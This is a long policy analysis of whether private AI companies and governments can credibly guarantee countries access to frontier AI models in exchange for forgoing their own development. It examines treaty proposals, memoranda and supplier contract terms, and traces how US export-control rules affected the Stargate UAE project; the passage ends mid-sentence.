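# Private companies and states as guarantors of access to frontier AI

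## What would it mean to guarantee a country access to frontier AI?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies train them, mostly in the United States and China, and people elsewhere mostly use them over a network while the models stay on the companies' servers. Researchers in AI governance have asked whether a treaty could offer this access in exchange for a commitment not to develop frontier AI. The state making that commitment, called the beneficiary state, would receive lasting use of the best models that others build.

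The idea draws on nuclear diplomacy, where the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology in exchange for assurances about military use. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, explain why a state might agree. States race partly because they fear what happens to the loser. A share in the winner's gains makes losing less harmful, so a state may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering an uncertain contest. They add that in some models of competition, sharing technology can instead bring a lagging state close enough to the front that it joins a race it would have sat out. This objection is strongest when the shared goods help the recipient build models, and weaker when they only help it use them. The argument for restraint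 also requires that the recipient find the commitment credible.

Other treaty proposals avoid this problem because the leaders would stop too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, argues for a halt to developing AI far beyond human ability, mainly because people might lose control of it. An access bargain lets some states keep building frontier AI, which they could then withhold from the others.

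### Paying first, receiving later

The beneficiary state gives up developing its own frontier AI at the start, but receives the guaranteed access one day at a time. Its researchers emigrate or train for other work, its investors put their money elsewhere, and no domestic company learns how to run a large training project.

A state that has abstained from building frontier AI would need a long time to reverse that choice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how states might leave such treaties, gives about 4 months as the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre and 12 months as the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale. Those builders already had chips, electricity and engineers. A state that had abstained for five years would first have to obtain all three, and as Dennis and colleagues point out, any one of these inputs is worth little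 without the others.

Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI require 4 months' notice of withdrawal. That period suits the treaty's aim of keeping the signatories ahead of an outsider that has just acquired the chips for a large training run. The same notice would help the beneficiary of an access guarantee much less, because even the fastest builder on record took about 4 months to build a data center, and the state would still have to train a model.

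Access over a network can end within hours. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave the AI developer Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order barring foreigners from its Fable 5 model, according to *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer.

A rough calculation shows how much trust the bargain needs. Let *A* be the value to a state of access that lasts, *D* the value of developing its own models, and *L* the value of its position if it gives up development and then loses access. If *p* is the chance that access lasts, the bargain beats going alone when

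*p* > (*D* − *L*) / (*A* − *L*).

With invented values of 100 for *A*, 40 for *D* and 20 for *L*, a 25 percent chance that the promise is kept is enough. But *L* will probably fall over time. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which had planned on shared benefits could be more vulnerable after losing them than it was before the deal. Hospitals, ministries and firms that had reorganised their work around a foreign model would all lose it at the same time. If *L* falls to −40, the required chance rises to 57 percent. A country therefore needs a more reliable promise as it makes more use of the access it was promised.

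One response is to make a cut-off easier to survive. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises states without frontier models to combine weaker models of their own with several separate import deals for the best ones. A treaty that barred only frontier development would still allow this. The strategy helps less if all the deals go through companies in the same country.

Another response is to keep the sacrifice partly reversible. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests small steps that each side can reverse. For example, China could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This suits a state that already has a programme to halt, but most potential beneficiaries have none. The prospect of payment could tempt some of them to start one. Justen notes that states might speed up their AI work to gain bargaining power.

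Neither response addresses the long term. Justen also considers a late stage at which the leading country has AI so powerful that it can break almost any commitment with little harm to itself. Other states may refuse a deal they would otherwise want merely because they believe this stage is coming. When it signs, a beneficiary state has to judge how a later government, and perhaps a different company, will behave with technology that does not yet exist.

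### Four things a state could receive

"Access" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in who can take them back.

| What the state receives | Who can stop it | How fast | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access: use of a model on the supplier's servers | The company, or its government by ordering the company to stop | Minutes to hours | Work already done with the model |
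| Model weights held locally: the numbers that make up the trained model | Nobody, in practice, for a copy already handed over; the company or its government for later versions | The copy keeps working but falls behind within months | A working, ageing model |
| Computing power | For rented capacity, the cloud provider or its government; for chips in the country, the exporting states, by refusing new ones | Rented capacity at once; owned chips as they go out of date | The chips, unless they carry a remote lock |
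| Money | The payer, for future payments | At the next payment date | Whatever has already arrived |

Hosted access is the easiest kind to provide and the easiest to degrade without formally ending it. Justen lists the settings a provider controls: which generation of model it offers (perhaps one to three behind its best), how heavily it filters answers, how closely it monitors use, how fast the model runs and how many copies may run at once. A company could supply a slow, heavily filtered model two generations old and still say it was providing access. A serious guarantee would therefore have to specify the model generation, the capacity, the permitted restrictions and who measures them.

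Weights are the opposite case because, according to Dennis and colleagues, recalling capable models becomes practically impossible once they have spread widely in a form that others can run. This permanence is why a beneficiary state would want the weights and why the country giving them away might object. Justen classes the transfer of frontier weights as "power-sharing" rather than ordinary benefit-sharing, meaning that it changes the balance between giver and receiver. Weights also become outdated. Finke puts American models about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap holds, a country that received the best American model today and nothing afterwards would be level with China's best in about 7 months and behind it from then on.

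A guarantee of computing power depends most on where the chips are. Dennis and colleagues see it as an advantage of cloud computing that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed, but for the recipient this is the danger. Chips in the country's own data centres are safer, though Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how exporters could keep some control over those too. A small extra processor on each chip would need a regularly renewed, cryptographically signed certificate, and without one the chip would slow down or stop. Belfield argues that even without such a lock, advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations overtake them within years or even months. Supplying chips also fits awkwardly with the treaty, since chips that run a frontier model may also help to train one. Justen suggests sharing computing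 power that permits only the use of existing models.

Money holds its value best once paid. A government can easily see whether it has arrived and can spend it on anything except access that a foreign government has forbidden a company to sell. Promises of future money are weaker. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

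### Supplier, home state, guarantor

Three roles are easy to confuse. The supplier is the company that runs the model and delivers the access. The home state is the state whose law governs the supplier and can stop its exports. The guarantor is whoever is answerable if access stops, whether or not it delivers the access itself. For example, a bank that guarantees a builder's contract doesn't do the building, but it pays if the builder abandons the job.

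A company that signs an access agreement is the supplier and may also be the guarantor. Its government can end the arrangement even if it has signed nothing. After the US government floated privileged access for "trusted partners" in 2026, CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, an analysis from a think tank on transatlantic affairs, warned that access would become a privilege the government could grant or remove at will. A treaty would make the home government a party to the guarantee, but that government would still need a company to run the model. Suppliers, governments and an international agency have already divided similar responsibilities for nuclear fuel.

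How much a guarantee is worth then depends on four things.

A guarantor must first be able to deliver access, because otherwise it can only offer compensation. A company has the servers and staff but needs its government's permission, and that government may have no model of its own. An international body has neither a model nor the power to give permission, unless someone has given it weights, chips or money beforehand.

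Many agreements between governments and companies state intentions without creating legal duties, and even a binding promise can be enforced only if a court or tribunal has authority over the party that made it. Dennis and colleagues observe that international commitments often lack the enforcement that domestic law provides, and therefore expect potential recipients to be sceptical.

A guarantor needs a reason to keep its promise when doing so would hurt its own interests, for example during a chip shortage or after a security scare. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI treaty would comply mainly to protect their reputation, and adds that reputation matters more if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A company might also keep its promise to a country that is a large market for it. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek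 and Snoeij, 2025) gives the example of India, which could press for its own terms because it was then the second-largest market for OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. A small country has no such leverage over a supplier, and even India has none over an American official who is worried about cyberattacks.

The last test of a guarantee is what remedy it provides if the promise is broken. The remedy could be a substitute supply, a payment, or release from the duty not to develop frontier AI. Release would give both sides their freedom back, but the state that kept its promise could not use that freedom for a year or more, while the other side would have kept building throughout.

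### Who would stand behind the promise?

The published proposals address these tests unevenly. Dennis and colleagues are the most direct about the danger. They write that leading states could renege, or could let a country grow dependent and then threaten to cut it off unless it adopts certain policies. They conclude that benefit-sharing would probably need "commitment and accountability mechanisms", but they do not design any. Their report lists the assurances that leading states and AI companies can offer as a topic for future international forums, without dividing responsibility between the two. Wiaterek and Snoeij likewise raise the problem as a question, asking what mechanisms could be set up and by whom.

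Justen discusses credibility in more depth than the others, and starts from the useful rule that a promise needs more credibility when the benefit is easier to revoke. A promise of hosted access therefore needs far more credibility than a promise of cash. Most of the tools Justen proposes match one of the tests. Formal treaties would create a legal duty, and a record of kept promises would give the United States a reason to keep the next one. For a remedy, Justen suggests penalties agreed in advance, including valuable assets that each party deposits with a neutral third party and forfeits if it defects, an idea Justen calls speculative. An international institution would check compliance. Justen also doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade a country to abandon a serious national AI programme, and thinks the United States might have to offer a share of power, such as a veto over important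 decisions about developing or releasing models.

These proposals assume that the American government can provide access to frontier AI. According to a footnote, however, the benefits may continue to go mainly to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the proposals are realistic only if those companies work closely with the government. A treaty could prohibit the United States from blocking exports without obliging anyone to run a model for the beneficiary state, however much it offered to pay.

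Belfield proposes two institutions, but neither fills this gap. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met international safety standards for frontier AI could import advanced chips. This requires less of a country than the access bargain does, since a participant would have to regulate frontier development but not give it up. The agreement also provides less, because compliance would lift a ban on buying chips without obliging any manufacturer to sell them, and Belfield names nobody who would make up for a missing delivery.

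The other institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. Participating countries would get hosted access from the centre, or licensed bodies in each country would receive the weights and serve local users. An international agency could supervise the recipients by overseeing the transfers and the licensed bodies, largely to prevent copying and dangerous modification. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the other partners. In a footnote, Belfield recalls that the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the atomic bomb after the war, even though both had contributed to the wartime project.

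The allies' protection in this scheme is their ability to leave. This gives some of them some leverage, because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms hold parts of the chip supply chain that the United States needs. But Belfield considers a rival project without the Americans very much a second-best option, and doubts that the East Asian allies could risk losing American military protection for it. Being able to leave would give no leverage to a country that had given up frontier development and made nothing the project needed.

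## Who has promised access since 2024, and what do the agreements bind them to?

No government has yet signed an access treaty. Those that want frontier AI for their schools, ministries or data centres have mostly dealt with the companies directly, and since May 2025 OpenAI has run a programme for such deals, OpenAI for Countries. Many of the agreements are memoranda of understanding, written statements of shared intentions that usually have no legal force. Ten of the better documented agreements are these:

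| Agreement | Signatories | What it offers | Does it bind? | Duration | Published remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonian schools, February 2025 | OpenAI, Estonian government | ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools, for secondary students and teachers | Contract unpublished | Not announced | None |
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | UK technology ministry, Anthropic | Joint exploration of AI in public services | No | Not stated | None |
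| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | OpenAI, G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank | A 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, ChatGPT nationwide | Contracts unpublished | Not announced | None |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | UK technology ministry, OpenAI | Joint search for uses of AI, possible investment | No | Not stated | None |
| US–UK technology deal, September 2025 | The two governments | Collaboration in science and technology | No | The United States later suspended it | None |
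| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | UK technology ministry, Google | Priority access to scientific AI tools for UK researchers | No | 36 months | None |
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | Australian industry ministry, Anthropic | Technical exchanges, research, skills | No | Not stated | None |
| Malta, May 2026 | OpenAI, Maltese government | ChatGPT Plus, a paid version, for citizens who complete a course | Contract unpublished | One year per person | None |
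| US public sector, September 2026 | OpenAI, US General Services Administration | Free licences, half-price usage | Yes | 27 months | Refund of unused fees if a service ends, in OpenAI's federal terms |
| Chile, November 2026 | OpenAI, Chilean science ministry | Joint exploration, training, help for startups | No | Not announced | None |

Companies signed nine of the ten agreements, though announced deals are a skewed sample because ministries that simply buy licences seldom publicise the purchase. Only five of the ten offer the use of a model or computing power: those for Estonia, the UAE, Malta, British scientists and the American public sector. The other five mainly offer to explore possible projects together. Chile's is typical. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement contains no investment or purchasing commitment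 and that a joint team will work out the goals later.

The US government is also more involved in these agreements than it appears from who signed them. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI says the Abu Dhabi project came from close coordination with the US government and thanks President Trump for making it possible. A US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI abroad supports the Chilean agreement, and OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner" of that programme.

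An agreement between two governments does not necessarily offer more. The US–UK deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, records "understandings" between "Participants", terms diplomats use when they do not want to create legal duties. Its stated purpose is to enable collaboration on opportunities of mutual interest.

### The British memoranda

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI's firmest commitments are to work with the technology ministry to identify uses for advanced models, to help it identify "potential routes" to new infrastructure, and to improve the government's understanding of capabilities and risks. Almost all the more specific provisions are optional. For instance, the partnership may include workshops on AI skills, and OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen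 for data centres. The memorandum does not specify a model, a number of users, a price or an end date.

The memorandum's closing lines describe it as voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to procurement decisions. OpenAI could therefore have closed its British service the day after signing without breaching it. OpenAI also gains no claim to government contracts, and the government gains no price, quota or priority if it later wants to buy.

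The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI gives Britain no say over the company's models and no right to use them. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, went further in the government's announcement, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, saying the partnership would give the country "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward".

Little happened at first under OpenAI's memorandum with the UK government. In March 2026, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the ministry, replying to a freedom of information request, said it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum. The reply covered roughly the first seven months of the agreement and became public after eight. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the request came from Valliance, an AI consultancy,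 which had also asked which problems the government had prioritised and how many projects had moved beyond experiments. Valliance has a commercial interest in complaining about slow delivery, but the statement that no trials had taken place came from the ministry.

The reply covers only one ministry's trials under the memorandum, so it does not rule out other government use of OpenAI's models. Officials had obtained access to these models before there was any memorandum. When it was signed, the UK government said that ChatGPT already underpinned several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant. One of them, Consult, used GPT-4o to sort responses to public consultations.

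The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) carries the same disclaimers as OpenAI's, but it led to a more definite arrangement. The ministry later selected Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Any enforceable duties for that project would come from the later arrangement.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) comes closest of the British texts to a promise of access. It runs for 36 months and lists the specialised tools to which British scientists "will receive priority access", including AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for weather forecasting. Priority technical access to the company's frontier models goes instead to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.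 The memorandum creates no financial commitments and no obligation to pursue a commercial agreement.

The Australian Government (2026) signed a similar text with Anthropic that is "not intended to have legal effect". In it, Anthropic states that it intends to "take steps towards" benefiting local companies and researchers through access to its infrastructure, but does not specify how much access or when.

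The full text of these four memoranda is public, and each includes a statement that it is not legally binding. The agreements for school licences and data centres are more likely to be binding, but their contracts are not public.

### Licences for a whole country

In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to Estonia's secondary schools, starting with the 10th and 11th grades by that September. The government would also get API services, which let its own software call OpenAI's models. The school version included OpenAI's "latest models", but the announcement contains no end date and no assurance that pupils would get newer models as OpenAI released them.

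OpenAI gives Maltese citizens who complete an AI course developed by the University of Malta one free year of ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI, 2026). This is useful as a trial, but a beneficiary state would need access for decades.

The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative* reports 165,000 free ChatGPT Edu licences for Kazakhstan, following a memorandum signed during President Tokayev's visit to the United States in November 2025. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Becomes First in Central Asia to Implement ChatGPT Edu in Education* lists the parties to the main agreement as OpenAI, Freedom Holding (a financial group) and Bilim Group (the regional partner). The state is not a party, so it may have no contractual claim of its own if access stops.

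Other deals also include parties outside government. The Greek memorandum with OpenAI includes the Onassis Foundation, a private charity. OpenAI's *Edu for Countries* lists eight participants in the first cohort of its education programme, and the Italian participant is a conference of university rectors.

### A data centre at home

Stargate UAE, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme of very large data centres, is a commitment to physical infrastructure. The plan is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026. The partners include G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. In return for the cluster, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States. Constantin reports that by November 2026 Abu Dhabi had signed four further deals with OpenAI, covering permits and investments.

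Even with servers on a country's own soil, the project depends on American chip licences, and OpenAI keeps control of its models. OpenAI writes in its security statement for OpenAI for Countries that nobody gains access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It adds that some advanced models may pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments", so it will assess the risk before deploying each new model. A partner country could therefore host one of the world's largest data centres and still not get the newest model.

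In the same statement, OpenAI says it is "proactively engaging" with US government bodies, "including those overseeing export controls", to make sure its partnerships comply. One of the programme's three guiding principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. This is sensible for a company under American law, and partners may benefit, since officials who have already reviewed a deal are perhaps less likely to object to it later. But a partner state should not expect OpenAI to take its side against the American government.

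### The suppliers' standard terms

A government that buys access without negotiating gets the same terms as a business. OpenAI's standard agreement explicitly covers foreign government bodies and gives them only the rights other customers have. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement deal with interruptions as follows:

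| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Termination | Either side at any time, with 30 days' notice from Anthropic; at once if Anthropic reasonably believes the law prohibits the service | Either side after a serious breach that the other fails to cure within 30 days, or if the other closes or enters insolvency proceedings |
| Suspension | Legal prohibition, security risk, misuse, a material rise in the cost of providing the service, or the loss of a necessary vendor | Legal requirement, breach by the customer, or a security emergency |
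| Changes | New terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately after a change in the law | Notice of any update that materially reduces what the service can do; the customer may then leave |
| Export law | No access for people, countries or uses that US law prohibits | The customer is responsible for compliance; no use outside a list of supported countries, which OpenAI may change |
| Events beyond control | No liability | No liability, including for "governmental action"; payment duties continue |
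| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

A newer version from OpenAI took effect in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the provisions of this version include suspension on legal grounds and a 12-month liability cap.

Anthropic may leave on 30 days' notice without needing a reason, so a customer could lose access even if no government interferes. Thirty days is far too short to build a frontier data centre. Anthropic may also suspend service if serving the customer has become materially more expensive. A business can manage that risk by keeping a second supplier, but a treaty that relied on these terms would let commercial conditions interrupt a beneficiary state's access.

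Neither agreement obliges the supplier to keep a particular model running. OpenAI's clause on updates is the closest to a rule on retiring models. It lets the customer terminate if an update makes the service materially worse, but the customer must decide within five business days of the notice and then give 30 days' written notice. This right is of little use to a customer with no alternative supplier. Anthropic's terms are even looser. They name no model and offer the service "as is", with no warranty that it will be uninterrupted.

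Both suppliers also forbid customers, with narrow exceptions, to use the service to develop competing AI models. An ordinary customer therefore may not use the foreign model's output to train a replacement for it. This restriction is a small part of what a beneficiary state would have to accept under an access treaty, but the customer gets no guarantee of access in return.

### What a ministry could claim after an official order

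Suppose a ministry pays a supplier $10 million a year for access to a model. The US government then orders the supplier to stop serving foreigners, and moving the ministry's services to another model costs $60 million.

The ministry would first have to show that the supplier broke the contract. Both agreements let the supplier suspend service when the law requires it, and Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the law prohibits serving the customer. The ministry could argue that the supplier had stopped more than the order covered. Bombach reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that, after the June 2026 order against foreign users, Anthropic disabled the models concerned for all customers. An American business might have used that difference in a claim, but a foreign ministry could not, because the order covered its staff.

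A European ministry could also dispute whether an American order counts as "applicable law", because its contract would be with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, under Irish law. But Anthropic's export clause refers to US law by name, which weakens this argument.

Even without a right to suspend, the supplier could rely on the clause about events beyond its control. OpenAI's clause lists governmental action, so the ministry would have to show that the export order was within the company's control, perhaps because the company had provoked it or had failed to apply for an available permit. Anthropic's one-sentence clause gives no examples, but an export order would probably fall within it. Anthropic also excludes all liability for losses from a suspension.

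If the ministry overcame these obstacles, the liability cap would normally limit its damages to the $10 million it had paid over the previous year. Anthropic's terms exclude the cost of buying a substitute, which makes up most of the ministry's loss. OpenAI's exclude indirect losses, and the two sides could dispute whether the cost of moving counts as indirect. OpenAI's cap would not apply in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but obeying an official order would hardly count as either.

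So even if the ministry won the full $10 million, it would still be $50 million short. If it has a 10 percent chance of winning that amount, its claim is worth $1 million before legal costs. Compensation on this scale would barely raise *L*, the value of a state's position after it loses access. The cap depends on fees paid, so it could be zero for a country with free licences. Kazakhstan would face a further obstacle if the standard OpenAI terms applied to its deal, because they exclude claims by anyone who is not a party to the contract.

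The ministry might even have to pay for a model it is not allowed to use. Under OpenAI's terms, fees are generally non-refundable, and a customer that has committed to minimum spending cannot normally cancel that commitment. If the contract ends early, the unpaid part is due immediately, unless the customer ended the contract for cause. The ministry may have no cause, because a lawful suspension is not a breach. However, an arbitrator might refuse to apply the terms that literally.

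Resolving a dispute would also take time. Anthropic's terms require the parties to attempt a settlement for 45 days before arbitration, and OpenAI's require 60. Anthropic's arbitration takes place in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else. A ministry could ask for an order restoring the service instead of money, which Anthropic's terms leave open, but a court is very unlikely to order an American company to violate American export law.

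### What the unpublished contracts might change

Suppliers do change these terms for an important enough customer. OpenAI's terms for US federal agencies, approved in April 2026, add a pro rata refund if the company discontinues a service, require it to keep performing while a dispute is pending, and limit any suspension to the time reasonably necessary. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a multi-year agreement for the American public sector, with free licences and half-price usage. The agreement runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026).

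The federal terms still let OpenAI suspend service when the law requires it, and they keep the 12-month cap, with a few more exceptions. Such a suspension is a smaller risk for the American government than for others, because its own officials issue the export orders.

Foreign governments may have obtained similar improvements. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, the signed order form takes precedence over the general terms. Estonia's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its order form fixes a price for five years, specifies a model generation or provides a refund, or whether Estonia accepted the standard terms unchanged. The agreements with the UAE and Malta are not public either, so it is also unclear whether the UAE has priority access to the computing power built on its territory, or what happens to Maltese users if OpenAI withdraws during their free year.

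Better contracts could make a cut-off less disruptive. A supplier could not lawfully agree to ignore an order to cut off access, but it could agree to pay for a replacement, warn the customer as soon as it hears of a possible order, or apply for permission to continue.

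## Which government permissions do these deals depend on?

Even with the best contract, a partner country would rely on permissions that only the US government can give. An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or technology to a foreign country or person. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants these licences and sets the rules on who needs one.

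Stargate UAE is a good project to follow, because American officials have announced many of the permissions it needed. The US government can stop a project of this kind at four points:

| Stage | What the US government controls | Position of Stargate UAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE, including chips made outside the United States | No licence needed since July 2026 for recipients on an approved list; G42's place on the list expires in April 2027 |
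| Servers | Sales of servers containing those chips, and transfers between companies inside the UAE | The same list applies |
| The data centre's customers | Large amounts of computing power for Chinese-headquartered firms | Licence needed since November 2026, even for approved recipients |
| Model weights | Copying a model onto servers abroad | The US removed its specific control on weights in November 2026, but officials can still restrict one company by letter |

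### From signature to delivery

The U.S. and UAE governments acted before the companies did. On 15 May 2025, their presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, based on a new framework between the two states, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The companies announced their 1-gigawatt project on that campus a week later, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on the UAE President's website.

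Neither announcement granted a licence to export chips. The UAE was then on an American list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and exporting the most advanced AI chips to almost any country on that list required a licence. That month, Nellis reported for Reuters that the first phase would open in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

The first large licences followed months of negotiation. Bloomberg valued them at several billion dollars, according to *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* in the newsletter Middle East AI News. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 itself and to the Saudi company Humain (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The limit applied to each company, and both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales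 to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42's limit is about a third of the 100,000 chips in the Reuters report, though the earlier licences may cover part of the rest. G42 (2025) welcomed the approval as a move "from planning to deployment", six months after the companies had announced the project.

Delivery took almost another six months. On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba, announced that a first batch of chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He said the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the project, would come online "very soon". On 26 October, 17 months after the launch, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described that capacity as expected in 2026.

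By then the plan for the site had changed because of a military threat, which no licence could address. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the UAE decided to replace the campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target.

When Al Otaiba announced the chips, he also said of the UAE's choice of American technology, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." Leicht advises importers to do the opposite and hold several separate deals. Committing exclusively to American technology may well have helped the UAE get its licences, but it leaves the country with less to fall back on if American policy changes.

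### The approved list

In July 2026 BIS changed the UAE's position again. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the country off the missile list and let approved recipients buy advanced chips without a licence. Everyone else in the UAE still needs one. The rule treats the recipients quite differently:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, have approval with no end date. State-owned companies and government contractors do not share it.
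- Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, have approval for themselves and their subsidiaries, also with no end date.
- G42 and a second Abu Dhabi company, Core42, have approval until 6 April 2027. It then lapses unless BIS decides otherwise.

The two Abu Dhabi companies must "become U.S. companies" to keep their approval beyond that date without a new application. The rule does not define this phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. Becoming a U.S. company could mean moving the headquarters to the United States or selling a majority of the shares to Americans. Either would bring the builder of the UAE's main AI project further under American law. MGX, another Emirati company, gets only a promise that BIS will look favourably on its licence applications.

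The most secure commercial approvals go to companies that the US government can already give orders to directly. This suits a supplier such as OpenAI but is less useful to a state that wants its own computing power, since a state-owned airline or hospital group would still need an American licence to buy advanced AI servers.

The controls continue after the equipment arrives. Transfers inside the UAE need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on the list. For example, G42 would need American permission to sell servers to an unlisted bank in the UAE. American rules also cover these chips when they are made outside the United States, provided that they have a specified connection to the country, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

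Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS judges each request by American security and foreign policy interests, so an applicant that meets every technical requirement can still be refused.

The UAE had a lot to offer in return. The rule cites its help against Iran, its status as a major defence partner and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to become the template for other strategic partners, but few of the states that might benefit could offer as much. BIS can also withdraw the permission by issuing another rule. American law exempts export-control rules of this kind from the usual requirements of advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect.

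### When did the Diffusion Rule end?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer. It also created a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, under a new classification, 4E091. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

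On 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, though some accounts say it ended on the day of the announcement. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) that BIS had "initiated a rescission" and would formalise it later. In July 2026 Covington noted that the rule was still part of the regulations.

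An instruction not to enforce a rule is easier to reverse than a repeal, and officials can reverse it for one country at a time, as BIS did for the UAE. Removing the UAE from the missile list in July 2026 would have freed its chip imports from the licence requirement that BIS was then enforcing. To keep control of those imports, BIS announced that it would enforce the worldwide requirement for the UAE. Covington explains that this requirement was in the regulations only because of the Diffusion Rule. Four months later BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which is hard to reconcile with its treatment of the UAE.

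Chinese companies never got the full benefit of the pause. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needed a licence anywhere outside the United States. The requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

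Companies elsewhere did not know what would come next. In May 2025 BIS had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace it and would work on other rules instead, Morgan Lewis reports. Because a data centre takes years to plan and pay for, an investor who signed a contract for one in June 2025 could not have known whether the chips for its second phase would need a licence.

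### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the new rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start complying. According to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so a foreign government that had spent a year building relations with the Commerce Department would have been dealing with the wrong officials.

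The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau cites a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

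The Malaysian company's position over these two years shows why the date of formal rescission can mislead:

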